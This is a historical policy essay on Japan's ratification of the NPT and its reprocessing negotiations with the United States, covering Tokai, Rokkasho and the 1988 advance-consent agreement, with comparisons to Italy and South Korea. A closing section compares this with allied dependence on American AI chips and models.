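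Carter chose Option 2. His instructions, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*, required Japan to agree publicly that it was too early to use plutonium in ordinary reactors, to separate only as much plutonium as its advanced reactor research needed, and to allow the IAEA to inspect continuously. Japan would also have to postpone "any major moves" towards a second plant, which would handle 1,500 tonnes a year.

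### The agreement of 12 September 1977

Smith negotiated in Tokyo from 29 August to 1 September. The Japanese did not want to commit to co-processing and asked to put off the decision for two years. In exchange, they offered to delay a plant for converting the liquid plutonium nitrate from Tokai into solid oxide, the form that reactor fuel requires. Japan had already paid a West German company $5 million of the plant's $15 million price. Smith valued the offer because it would delay Japan's ability to make plutonium fuel and show that Japan had not ruled out co-processing.

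The governments signed the agreement on 12 September. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years, but would store the separated plutonium and postpone the conversion plant. *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan* describes the agreed position as a shared view that plutonium "poses a serious proliferation danger". Washington made the safeguards finding that the 1968 clause required, but only for this amount of fuel.

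The 99-tonne cap was less than half of what the plant could handle in one year, but it did little to constrain Japan. The plant ran so slowly that Japan expected to reach the cap only in early 1981, more than three years later, and the two governments extended the deadline accordingly. Spent fuel of that kind is a little under 1 per cent plutonium, so 99 tonnes still held several hundred kilograms, enough for dozens of bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first bomb.

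American negotiators had also made Japan recognise that it could not use American fuel at Tokai after the two years unless it accepted co-processing, but they did not enforce this. In 1979 a State Department official said he still hoped that Japan would convert the main plant, and his Japanese counterpart, Atsuhiko Yatabe, replied that this would be difficult and take a long time. The plant kept running on the old process, so Japan kept the capability it wanted after giving up some time and money in 1977.

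### The fuel cycle study

Carter hoped to persuade other countries through the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a technical study that opened in Washington in October 1977. The United States wanted the study to find ways of producing nuclear power without separated plutonium. Japan had promised to support it and had postponed several of its own decisions until the result. Japan would find it hard to defend a second reprocessing plant if the study supported Carter's position, but Washington would lose its best argument if it did not.

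Japan and Britain jointly chaired the working group on reprocessing. Britain had a commercial interest in the matter, since it and France were selling reprocessing to Japanese power companies, whose payments helped finance new plants in both countries. Mansfield correctly predicted that Japan would not go so far to meet American concerns that it broke with the European consensus. Japan no longer had to argue with the United States alone.

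The study ended in early 1980 without the alternatives that Carter had wanted. According to the National Security Archive, its participants did not rank the different fuel cycles by their risk of proliferation, and found no technical way to remove the risk from reprocessing. Some did not accept the American view that plutonium was uneconomic in ordinary reactors. One American official complained that the Europeans had insisted on the "intellectually dishonest" conclusion that separated plutonium was not much more dangerous than spent fuel. The complaint has force, since intense radiation protects the plutonium in spent fuel. But the study needed the agreement of countries committed to reprocessing, so it was unlikely to condemn the practice.

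The result let Japanese officials say that they had waited for an international answer, as promised, and that the answer did not require them to stop reprocessing. It did not give Japan a right to reprocess.

### From single permissions to advance consent

Meanwhile, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 had called for the renegotiation of existing co-operation agreements and tightened American control over the reprocessing of American fuel. Japanese companies needed separate approval each time they wanted to send spent fuel to Britain or France. In September 1978 a subcommittee of the House Committee on International Relations held public hearings on pending applications. The record, *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1978), includes analyses of the cases of two Japanese utilities, Tokyo Electric and Kansai Electric. Mansfield called the repeated requests a "rather embarrassing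 process" for Japan. They were also a commercial risk, because Japanese companies had agreed to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs of new European plants and faced penalties if Washington stopped the shipments.

In April 1980 Smith proposed replacing these single approvals with multi-year general approvals for countries with advanced programmes and good records. He argued that Japan and the Europeans would continue with plutonium whatever Washington did, and that they already considered the United States an unreliable supplier. Obstructing Japan, he said, would do "major damage" to the relationship. Holbrooke agreed, warning that a refusal to change would seem insensitive to Japan's most basic security and economic needs.

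Gerald Oplinger, of the National Security Council staff, disagreed with almost all of this. He saw little evidence that governments, as opposed to their nuclear bureaucracies, cared so much about the issue. He thought the United States had more influence than Smith admitted, because it controlled nearly all the fuel for the planned Japanese plant and more than half of the fuel for the new European ones. If those plants opened, they would produce a surplus of several hundred tonnes of plutonium by 2000, far more than breeder research could use. Robert Gallucci, at the State Department, added that nobody had to assume breeders were inevitable.

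They had support within Japan. In the summer of 1980 the American embassy learned that a draft report by the Japanese Atomic Energy Research Institute, a quasi-governmental body, concluded that Tokai could meet all foreseeable research needs and that Japan did not need a second plant. A White House official called it "something of a bombshell". But Yatabe had told Smith that Japan "simply had to" pursue the second plant, and he could not guarantee that it would produce only as much plutonium as Japan could use.

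Carter allowed Smith to explore the idea but reserved the right to drop it. He lost the November election before the talks produced anything. That month, as officials prepared for the 99-tonne allowance to run out, the US State Department's *US-Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility* referred to the "significant strains" of 1977. In Carter's last week in office, his government allowed Japan to reprocess another 50 tonnes to keep the plant open, under the terms in the State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981).

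Ronald Reagan gave Japan most of what Smith had suggested. In July 1981 he said the United States would not "inhibit or set back civil reprocessing" in advanced countries where it posed no proliferation risk. On 30 October the two governments agreed that Tokai could run at full capacity while they worked out a lasting arrangement. Ambassador Yoshio Okawara, who had canvassed LDP leaders for the NPT in 1975, signed for Japan. The *Joint Determination for Reprocessing of Special Nuclear Material of United States Origin* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) cites Japan's continued adherence to the NPT as one of the considerations behind the decision. Japan agreed to mix its plutonium with uranium after separating the two, a much weaker form of the co-processing Carter had sought.

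The governments missed their own December 1984 deadline for a lasting arrangement. They reached one in January 1987, when Japan's trade ministry announced that "blanket consent" would replace the old restrictions, according to *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The new treaty, the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, replaced the 1968 agreement in July 1988.

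Under the new system, Washington consented in advance to reprocessing at listed Japanese plants, so Japanese companies no longer had to ask about each batch of fuel. Japan could add other plants once it had arranged suitable safeguards. In return, Japan accepted the wider American rights of consent that the 1978 law required. The United States can suspend its consent in exceptional cases that seriously increase the risk of proliferation or threaten American security, and the agreement gives withdrawal from the NPT as an example. Twelve years after Japan ratified the treaty, its reprocessing rights therefore came to depend partly on staying in it.

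| From | What the United States allowed | What Japan accepted |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | 99 tonnes at Tokai | Delay of the conversion plant and of major moves towards a second reprocessing plant |
| January 1981 | 50 tonnes more | No major moves before June 1981 |
| October 1981 | Up to 210 tonnes a year at Tokai | Mixing plutonium with uranium; more work on safeguards |
| July 1988 | Reprocessing at listed plants, without separate requests | Wider American consent rights, with suspension in exceptional cases |

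The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended on 17 July 2018. Neither government asked to end or renegotiate it, so it continued automatically on the same terms, including Japan's advance consent. It now has no fixed term, and either government can terminate it at any time on six months' notice.

### The plutonium that Japan could not use

Two weeks after the extension, on 31 July 2018, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the country's plutonium stock. The National Security Archive cites a Reuters report that pressure from the United States and China had influenced the decision. The United States had not demanded new terms when the thirty years ended, but the possibility of termination probably made Japan more attentive to American complaints.

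Japan did accumulate the plutonium surplus that Oplinger had feared. Its prototype breeder reactor, Monju, ran for only 250 days in more than twenty years, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it. By 2017 Japan owned about 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which about 11 tonnes were in Japan.

At the end of 2024 Japan's stock of separated plutonium was about 44.4 tonnes. About 8.6 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 14.1 in France, where Japanese companies had sent their spent fuel. These figures come from Japan's Cabinet Office and also appear in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), which is hostile to Japan. The domestic stock alone is enough for more than a thousand bombs at 8 kilograms each. Another 191 tonnes remained unseparated in spent fuel.

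The second plant that Yatabe insisted on is at Rokkasho, in northern Japan. Construction began in 1993, and the plant separated some plutonium in trials between 2006 and 2008. In August 2024 its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion for the twenty-seventh time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. Tokai has stopped reprocessing, and its operator is dismantling it.

At full capacity, Rokkasho could separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A large ordinary reactor that uses plutonium in about a third of its fuel consumes roughly half a tonne a year, so Japan would need around sixteen such reactors to use it all. Only four have used such fuel since the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Unless many more do so, Japan can keep its 2018 promise only by running Rokkasho well below capacity.

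Some analysts think that Japan tolerates this waste because the plutonium has a diplomatic use. Albessard (2022), in *Japan's nuclear latency*, argues that Japan's ability to build a bomb quickly, in six months to a year by common estimates, restrains China and North Korea and encourages Washington to strengthen its guarantees. He leaves open whether Japan intended this, and notes that the historian Akira Kurosaki attributes much of the programme's survival to bureaucratic inertia. The American papers on Tokai fit the inertia explanation better, though a programme sustained by inertia could still worry Japan's neighbours. Officials in 1977 feared a quarrel over energy and national pride, and the documents the National Security Archive released from those years contain no mention of any Japanese interest in weapons.

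### South Korea's request for the same rights

Smith and colleagues warned Carter in 1977 that normal reprocessing at Tokai might lead Brazil, Pakistan or India to demand equal treatment. The most persistent demand has come from South Korea, where people ask why their country doesn't have the same rights as Japan. Like Japan, South Korea is an American ally with a large nuclear industry and no permanent site for its spent fuel.

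There are several reasons why the United States has accepted reprocessing in Japan but not in South Korea, and South Koreans find few of them satisfactory. South Korea had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, while Japan was building a declared plant under inspection. In 1992 South Korea agreed with North Korea that neither would have reprocessing or enrichment plants, a promise the North has long since broken. Japan's plant was also almost ready before American policy changed, which made it much harder for the United States to refuse, but this has nothing to do with South Korea's reliability.

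South Korea's 2015 agreement with the United States allowed some research on treating spent fuel but did not include the kind of advance consent Japan had obtained in 1988. In November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae Myung, the two governments announced that the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, subject to American law and the existing agreement. South Korea still had to negotiate consent like Japan's.

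### The dispute over the non-nuclear principles

Japan's plutonium attracted more attention when the country's leaders began to question the three non-nuclear principles, which Satō had stated in 1967. On 11 November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi declined to tell the Diet that the government's new security documents would keep the principles unchanged. In December an official in her office told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, responded that the government still upheld the principles. Takaichi had not settled the question by October 2026.

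In an April 2026 working paper for the NPT review conference, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused Japan of coveting nuclear weapons and of being "only inches away" from the threshold. The paper is partisan, and China is a nuclear-weapon state that is enlarging its own arsenal. It treats one official's opinion as evidence of national policy, and describes Japan as having an "operational" reprocessing plant when Tokai had closed and Rokkasho was unfinished. But its figures for the plutonium stock are accurate, and American officials made the same complaint in 1980 that Japan had far more plutonium than it could use.

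The paper also blurs the difference between the principles and the treaty. Acting against the first two principles would break the NPT, but the third, against letting nuclear weapons into Japan, goes further than the treaty. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in several NATO countries that belong to the NPT, and maintains that this is lawful because it retains control of them. Under that interpretation, which China disputes, Takaichi could drop the third principle without putting Japan in breach of the treaty.

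China asked the conference to urge closer and more frequent IAEA inspections in Japan, partly because of statements by Japanese politicians. Japan could object that this conflicted with the parity clause of 1977, which promised it treatment no less favourable than other states received. The conference ended without an agreed document, so it did not settle the point.

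## Did benefits or dependence on the United States decide it?

American reactor fuel could be a reward for joining the NPT or something Japan stood to lose by staying out. An offer to supply treaty members was a benefit if Japan had no claim to the fuel, but a hint that non-members might not get enough was a threat if Japan was already counting on it. Japan would receive the same uranium in either case, so one cannot tell the two explanations apart without first deciding what supply Japan would have had outside the treaty.

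### Choosing a baseline

A sensible baseline for separating benefits from pressure is what Japan could expect in early 1974, just before India's test, if it stayed out of the treaty, made no weapons and kept its material under safeguards. The 1968 agreement with the United States covered fuel for a list of Japanese reactors, and the enrichment contracts did not require Japan to join. In August 1973 Nixon had offered more co-operation on enrichment without asking for ratification in return. The United States also remained committed to defending Japan. Anything better than this that came with membership was a benefit, and anything worse that Japan faced outside the treaty was pressure, which could work only because Japan depended on others.

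The incentive to join then has two parts:

benefit = position inside the treaty − baseline

pressure = baseline − position outside the treaty

incentive to join = benefit + pressure

Whether the gain from joining the treaty counts as a benefit or as pressure depends on the date of the baseline, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in early 1974 a Japanese power company saw a 95 per cent chance of getting its fuel on time over the next decade. By 1976 suppliers have tightened their rules, and the company puts the chance at 80 per cent if Japan stays outside the treaty and 97 per cent if it joins. Joining is then worth 17 percentage points. Compared with 1974, only 2 of those points are a benefit, and the other 15 are pressure, because they make up for what the new rules took away. Someone who took Japan's position outside the treaty in 1976 as the baseline would count all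 17 as a benefit.

If Japan's position in early 1974 is the baseline, worry about fuel for existing reactors is evidence of dependence. Better access to advanced foreign technology, which nobody had promised Japan, would have been a benefit. Equal inspections are harder to classify because Japan would not have needed them outside the treaty. They mainly made joining less burdensome. But in January 1975 the Japanese Foreign Ministry argued that NPT inspections would be simpler than Japan's existing ones and would protect industrial secrets better, so they may also have been a modest gain.

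The United States deliberately combined help with control, a policy Akiyama calls "atoms for alliance." It gave its allies nuclear technology and protection against nuclear attack, and in return it gained a say over what they did with the material. Japan had also chosen much of its dependence. Its first commercial reactor, which began producing power in 1965, was a British design that ran on natural uranium. Japanese power companies then switched to American light-water reactors, which were cheaper to build but needed enriched uranium. By 1975, the bargain they had found attractive a decade earlier had left them reliant on American fuel.

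### Testing the predictions

If benefits decided the matter, we would expect Japan to have ratified soon after it got the terms it wanted, and to have obtained something that states which joined promptly did not. We would also expect the United States to have offered rewards that only members of the treaty could have, and officials in Tokyo to have argued mainly about gains.

If Japan ratified because it depended on the United States, we would expect ratification to have followed an American request or a new danger to Japan's fuel or defence. We would expect American officials to have exploited that danger, or at least let the Japanese see it. We would also expect officials in Tokyo to have argued mainly about what Japan would lose by refusing, and Japan to have joined without getting much in return.

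| Prediction about | What happened | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Japan ratified 31 months after the understanding on inspections, nearly 25 months after India's test and 15 months after Ingersoll's formal request | Dependence, slightly; but Miki announced his decision before the request |
| American behaviour | Nixon privately favoured delay; after India's test, officials pressed for ratification with hints about fuel and vague rewards | Neither before the test; dependence afterwards, weakly |
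| Arguments in Tokyo | Officials cited fuel, technology, reputation and equal inspections; party specialists cared most about defence | Both |
| Terms | Japan got a parity clause and agreed limits on inspections, but no guarantee of fuel or reprocessing and no new defence commitment | Benefits on inspections; dependence on the rest |

In a milder version of the dependence explanation, Japan might have given way because it knew what Washington could do, even if Washington did nothing. This is hard to disprove, since it is consistent with American silence as well as with an American threat. But if dependence alone had been enough, Japan should have ratified soon after signing, when it had the fewest alternative suppliers. By Akiyama's figures, the American share of the world's power reactor exports fell from 66 per cent in the 1960s to 44 per cent in the 1970s, and the American share of the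 enriched uranium market also shrank. However, Japan had more reactors to fuel by 1975, so its need for uranium was growing even as new suppliers appeared.

### Two awkward facts

The dependence explanation is hard to reconcile with American advice at the time. Nixon's private advice to Satō in January 1972 favoured delay, Kissinger repeated it, and nobody withdrew it until after India's test. A Japanese government that simply did what the president wanted would have had no reason to ratify in those years.

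Japan's actions do not fit the argument that it waited because Nixon told it to, and that obedience therefore explains both the delay before 1974 and the ratification after it. Japanese negotiators opened talks with the IAEA five months after the San Clemente conversation and reached their understanding on inspections while Nixon's advice still stood. According to The Japan Times, working-level American officials also proposed including a promise of ratification in the 1973 joint statement, and the Japanese refused without visible consequences.

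Early scholars did not know about Nixon's advice. Frankel wrote in 1977 that American attitudes were "consistently in favour" of ratification, but O'Mahoney uses the declassified conversations to show that this was false.

Nixon's preference is stronger evidence against the claim that Washington forced Japan into the treaty than against the claim that Japanese politicians took their cues from Washington. The treaty's opponents stressed American indifference, an argument that could only persuade a party that cared what the Americans wanted. In April 1975 the LDP's vice-president, Shiina, was still worried by a report that Washington gave ratification a low priority. According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's record, Deputy Minister Okawara replied that he knew of the opinion of a "professor Hellman" but doubted that it represented the American government. If Okawara had identified the source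 correctly, one academic's view was enough to worry a senior figure in the ruling party.

The benefits explanation also has a problem, because Japan got its main term in November 1973 and still did not ratify. Its unfinished inspection system explains only some of the delay. The Japanese Foreign Ministry had said that disarmament and security mattered too, but in an August 1974 table of arguments, its officials already listed progress on all three of Japan's conditions since 1970 as a reason to join. In the next column, they recorded the opponents' view that there had been "no satisfactory progress". Japan did not ratify for another 21 months.

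Both columns make sense if different groups in Japan wanted different things. By 1974 the terms satisfied the diplomats who had negotiated them and the nuclear industry that would be subject to them. They did little to satisfy LDP members who objected to giving up the freedom to build a bomb, or to relying on the United States for another 20 years. Those members wanted a renewed defence pledge, which they did not get until 1975.

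### Did suppliers trade fuel for membership?

O'Mahoney makes the strongest case that suppliers decided Japan's ratification. He argues that India's nuclear test led the United States and Canada to threaten access to nuclear fuel and technology, and that their leverage was crucial to ratification in Japan, Italy and South Korea. In Japan's case, he describes something milder than a threat, saying that American officials gave the Japanese the impression that supply would be less secure outside the treaty. He accepts that Japan had other considerations, including its talks with the IAEA.

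O'Mahoney presents good evidence that Japanese industry became alarmed. He also cites a good analysis by Ogawa of the Diet's discussions in May 1975 and March 1976, which found that the future of nuclear power was one of four main issues. This shows that fuel was important, but not that it was decisive. O'Mahoney also takes the American staff meeting of August 1974 as evidence that the Japanese mainly wanted to know whether membership would bring extra incentives. The meeting touched on making access to enrichment and reprocessing plants conditional on joining. Such access would have been a real benefit by the baseline used here, but none of the later American messages he quotes offered it to Japan.

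Swango (2014), whose work O'Mahoney disputes, studied the diplomatic records of the treaty's negotiation. He reasoned that if states had traded their right to nuclear weapons for nuclear assistance, the negotiators should have shared that understanding. He found no evidence that they did, and concluded that the United States was unwilling to use fuel as leverage to make states join. The Japanese evidence up to 1973 supports him, since Nixon offered Japan help with enrichment just after it had refused to promise ratification. But Swango's finding covers how governments designed the treaty in the 1960s, and O'Mahoney's documents show a change of policy after May 1974.

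*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that, on average across many countries, NPT members were no more likely than others to receive civil nuclear technology, and by one measure were less likely to sign a co-operation agreement with a supplier. On its face, this contradicts the idea that joining brought nuclear help.

O'Mahoney answers that the average may hide the effect. For example, suppliers might warn ten countries that they could lose their fuel if they stay out of the treaty. The seven that need the fuel most would ratify and keep receiving it. The other three would stay out because they need little help, or because a supplier wants to help them anyway, as the United States wanted to help Egypt and Israel. A researcher would then find both members and non-members receiving assistance and might conclude that membership made no difference, even though fear of losing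 fuel had brought seven countries into the treaty.

This is a fair point about statistics, but if the absence of any cut-off shows that threats succeeded, no pattern of supply could ever show that they were irrelevant. Statistical studies can show how suppliers usually behaved, but not why Japan ratified in June 1976. Whether threats influenced that decision has to be judged from evidence of the threats themselves. The known record contains hints and friendly warnings, most of them from after Miki decided to proceed.

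### Superpower pressure and party politics

Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine bargain and coercion in one theory. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could prevent the wide spread of nuclear weapons only by working together to coerce some states. The superpowers could do this only if the treaty offered most states enough that they complied willingly. Coe and Vaynman found support for this in the treaty's negotiation and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

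Japan does not fit easily on either side of that division. It was too reluctant to count as a willing member, but for four years after it signed, the American president discouraged the pressure that the theory requires. In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, which discusses this article and several related ones, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argued that American and Soviet leaders put wider Cold War strategy first when it clashed with non-proliferation. Nixon's wish to keep China uneasy is a good example. The theory describes American policy towards Japan better after 1974, although even then Kissinger and his officials stopped well short of coercion.

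Gibbons (2022), in *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, gives American influence more credit, treating American diplomacy and policy as decisive in bringing Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the treaty. She grants that domestic economic interests fit parts of the Japanese case. According to a review of her book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, she expects states less aligned with American interests to take more effort to persuade, such as high-level attention, rewards or joint pressure from the United States and its allies. Japan was a close ally, yet it held out for six years. Her argument can explain this delay, since the two most powerful Americans involved were working against their own State Department for much of that time. It explains less well why Miki committed himself in January 1975, before Washington had formally asked.

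Scholars writing closer to the time of ratification focused mainly on Japanese politics. Okimoto (1975), in *Japan's Non-Nuclear Policy*, judged that India's test had complicated the debate and probably made ratification harder. Endicott (1977), in *The 1975-76 Debate Over Ratification of the NPT in Japan*, suggested that access to Canadian uranium may have mattered. Frankel used the case to test the idea that domestic politics works in much the same way in all democracies, despite very different forms. He showed how much of the work of securing ratification consisted of winning over the governing party. Cho (1981), in *Japan's Ratification Of The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, found that power was so dispersed among the LDP's factions and other groups that only the prime minister could assemble a "minimum working consensus", and considered Miki's personal role instrumental.

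These studies explain well why a treaty the Foreign Ministry wanted took so long to ratify, and why a weak prime minister had to hold private dinners to get it through. They do not provide a third explanation equal to benefits and dependence, because Miki and his allies still had to tell their colleagues why Japan should join, and they talked about fuel, technology, reputation and American protection. Party politics determined whose worries counted and how long it took to answer them.

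Hughes (2007) points out in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)* that Japan's restraint fits both an explanation based on norms against nuclear weapons and one based on American protection, so the norms do not settle the question either.

### Italy and South Korea

Like Japan, Italy was an American ally that imported its reactor fuel and had signed the treaty without ratifying it. As a member of Euratom it had a signed safeguards agreement from April 1973, so it was further ahead on inspections than Japan, but it still held back. India's test set off a long argument in the Italian parliament and press, and O'Mahoney describes a small group of senior diplomats, led by Roberto Gaja and Roberto Ducci, who hoped to delay or avoid ratification.

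The suppliers were much blunter with Italy than with Japan. The president of Enel, the Italian state power company, had asked President Ford for help financing new nuclear plants. The State Department wanted Kissinger to link ratification to loans from the Export-Import Bank, the American agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods. In January 1975 Iklé warned an Italian diplomat that without ratification "Congress would assert itself" and co-operation on nuclear power and credit could suffer. When Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March, the Canadians said they would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium only after it ratified. Italy ratified the treaty on 2 May.

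Before giving in, Italy tried to keep its fuel supply without joining the treaty. It asked for a waiver that would have applied Euratom's safeguards agreement to Italy even if it never joined, which would have satisfied suppliers who insisted on safeguards. It was told that the agreement would not enter into force until Italy and the other states concerned were all parties to the NPT. The request shows that Italy was responding to pressure. Prime Minister Aldo Moro wrote to his ambassador in Tokyo that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". O'Mahoney quotes nothing so direct from Miki or Miyazawa. The closest Japanese equivalent is a government representative's warning to a Diet committee, made to win votes.

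South Korea relied on American protection even more than Japan did, with American troops on its soil and a hostile North Korea across the border. Many scholars have assumed that Washington made it ratify the treaty. Their main evidence is a resolution that Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced on 7 March 1975 to hold up an Export-Import Bank loan for a South Korean reactor. South Korea ratified on 23 April.

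O'Mahoney shows that this sequence starts too late. Canada was negotiating to sell South Korea a power reactor and a research reactor, and on 19 December 1974 the Canadian cabinet made ratification a condition of the power reactor sale. The Canadian foreign minister told Seoul of the condition in a letter on 6 January 1975. South Korean ministers met on 23 January and recommended accepting it. The same day, an American official told a Canadian diplomat that the United States had taken "no specific actions" to make ratification a condition of anything. By 26 February, nine days before Stevenson acted, a Canadian diplomat had learned confidentially that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify.

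However, O'Mahoney notes another scholar's finding that the South Korean government believed American concerns lay behind the Canadian letter. If so, Seoul may have been responding to Washington as well as to Canada, which set the condition. South Korea also continued its secret nuclear weapons programme after ratification, until December 1976.

The comparison weakens the view that an ally's general reliance on the United States was enough to bring it into the treaty. South Korea, the most dependent of the three, showed little interest until a supplier attached an explicit condition to the sale of a reactor. It then ratified in three and a half months. Italy ratified within two months of Trudeau's visit. As far as the records show, Japan never faced such a condition, and it took far longer. Divisions in its ruling party and the Lockheed scandal explain much of the difference, but it was also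 under less pressure. O'Mahoney suggests that the United States put less pressure on its allies than Canada did because a quarrel over the treaty could have spread to its many other dealings with them.

### What might have happened otherwise

On balance, India's nuclear test probably brought ratification forward, despite the damage it did at first. Without the test, the treaty's opponents in Tokyo would have lacked one of their best arguments, and Tanaka might not have said in June 1974 that Japan was reconsidering. But Washington would have had little reason to change its policy. Even after the explosion, Kissinger remained sceptical for months. Miki would probably still have become prime minister, since Tanaka fell over his finances, and he would probably still have wanted to ratify. But his colleagues could have cited Nixon's advice, and nobody in the American government would have been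 willing to contradict it.

If the United States had lacked leverage over Japan's nuclear fuel, say because Japan had its own enrichment plants, the nuclear industry would have had less reason to lobby for ratification. The Foreign Ministry could still have argued that Japan needed foreign technology and a reputation free of suspicion. West Germany, a partial parallel, was developing enrichment with Britain and the Netherlands, yet its parliament approved the treaty before India's test and before the Americans had begun to press anyone. O'Mahoney finds that West Germany was never a target of the American campaign. A Japan with secure fuel might well have joined too, though perhaps not in 1976. The upper house voted on the last day of the session, under a prime minister whose party was trying to remove him, and a slightly weaker campaign could have missed that date.

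If Kissinger had merely declined to repeat the American defence commitment in April 1975, the LDP's specialists might have kept the treaty from going to the Diet that month. They plainly valued the repetition. Raizō Matsuno, head of the party's Policy Research Council, told Okawara that it was very good to see such results from Miyazawa's trip. But the Diet then put the treaty off twice, so the government could have submitted it several months later and still had it approved in May 1976, provided that the Americans had agreed to repeat the commitment by then.

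Removing American protection altogether would have changed much more. Since 1970 either government had been free to end the security treaty on a year's notice, while the NPT would bind Japan until 1995 unless it invoked the withdrawal clause. If Japan had expected to face China and the Soviet Union alone, it would have had a serious reason to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, and its government might never have signed.

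### Joining, the date and the terms

American protection therefore helps most to explain why Japan joined at all, but it worked by making membership tolerable, not through any threat to withdraw that protection. Japan had already renounced nuclear weapons, had an ally to deter attacks on it, and could do little with its theoretical freedom to build a bomb. It lost little by giving up that freedom, and staying out exposed it to suspicion and to stricter suppliers. These were all reasons to join, so Japan would probably have done so eventually even if one of them had been missing. If Japan had still been outside the NPT in 1977, it could not have cited membership when asking President Carter to let it open the Tokai reprocessing plant, and the pressure to ratify would have been far greater.

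The date of ratification owes more to politics in Tokyo and Washington than to benefits or dependence on the United States. Nixon's advice helped opponents of ratification in Tokyo, but India's nuclear test caused Washington to reverse it, which took an argument away from them. Miki was willing to act on the reversal, but the LDP and the Lockheed scandal delayed ratification for another year and a half. Fear for the fuel supply helped hold the coalition together during that time. It does not explain why Miki moved in January 1975, before the suppliers' group had approved its guidelines and a year before the American embassy reported alarm in industry.

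The benefits explanation best accounts for the terms Japan obtained. Japan refused to ratify until it knew how the IAEA would treat it, and it won a parity clause that the Europeans did not have. But nearly all the value of waiting came before the end of 1973. Over the next two and a half years, Japan gained only a public repetition of the American defence pledge and time to prepare an inspection system. The delay also left Japan without a vote at the first review conference, and Japan gained no firmer claim to American fuel and no right to reprocess it.

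## What Japan's terms suggest for allies building advanced AI

American allies now depend on the United States for advanced AI in some of the ways that Japan depended on it for reactor fuel. Most of the strongest AI models come from a few American companies, and developers almost everywhere train their models on GPUs, specialised processors that mainly come from the American company Nvidia. Developers of closed models keep the weights, the numbers that training produces, and sell access over the internet, which they can cut off. Developers of open-weight models have less control because they publish the weights, which anyone can use to run the model on their own computers.

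### National models on American chips

On 30 June 2026 the new Japanese company Noetra and the national research institute AIST won a public tender to build models for robots and industry. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda founded Noetra, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory*. The government will provide up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years. It will provide the first 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on progress. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, describes the aim as reducing Japan's reliance on American and Chinese AI.

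Noetra will train these models on 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. It plans to make the weights available to Japanese developers alongside Nvidia's software and open models, according to NVIDIA (2026). Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per GPU, which puts the total at about $1.5 billion, more than three-fifths of the project's first-year budget. The market research company IDC (2026) calls the plan "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence".

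South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national AI model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that three teams remained by August 2026 and that the government would lend them about 1,000 Nvidia GPUs for the rest of the year. Officials had just eliminated a fourth team, Motif Technologies, because they thought its model was less usable, although the model ranked tenth in the world on a leading benchmark and first outside the United States and China.

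The government will choose two finalists in February 2027 and start a separate, larger programme in March, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The new programme has 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this, over four-fifths, will buy 10,000 GPUs from the American company Nvidia, and that the programme aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models.

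Britain and France rely on the same supplier. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. The British government has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic companies, and its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, contains about 5,400 Nvidia chips. France has Mistral AI, a private company that publishes the weights of many of its models. In June 2025 Mistral and Nvidia announced a French computing platform that would start with 18,000 Nvidia systems. Companies in all four countries also use American models, often through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

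### What Washington lets its allies have

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and fourteen other partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries could buy only limited quantities, and the US government continued to bar sales to China, Russia and other adversaries. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but largely exempted trusted companies in the top tier.

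The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect, and turned to promoting exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications, partly to keep them from buying Chinese ones. The United States signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that autumn, and in December all three joined its Pax Silica declaration on secure AI supply chains. Another effort to secure these supply chains followed in November 2026, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

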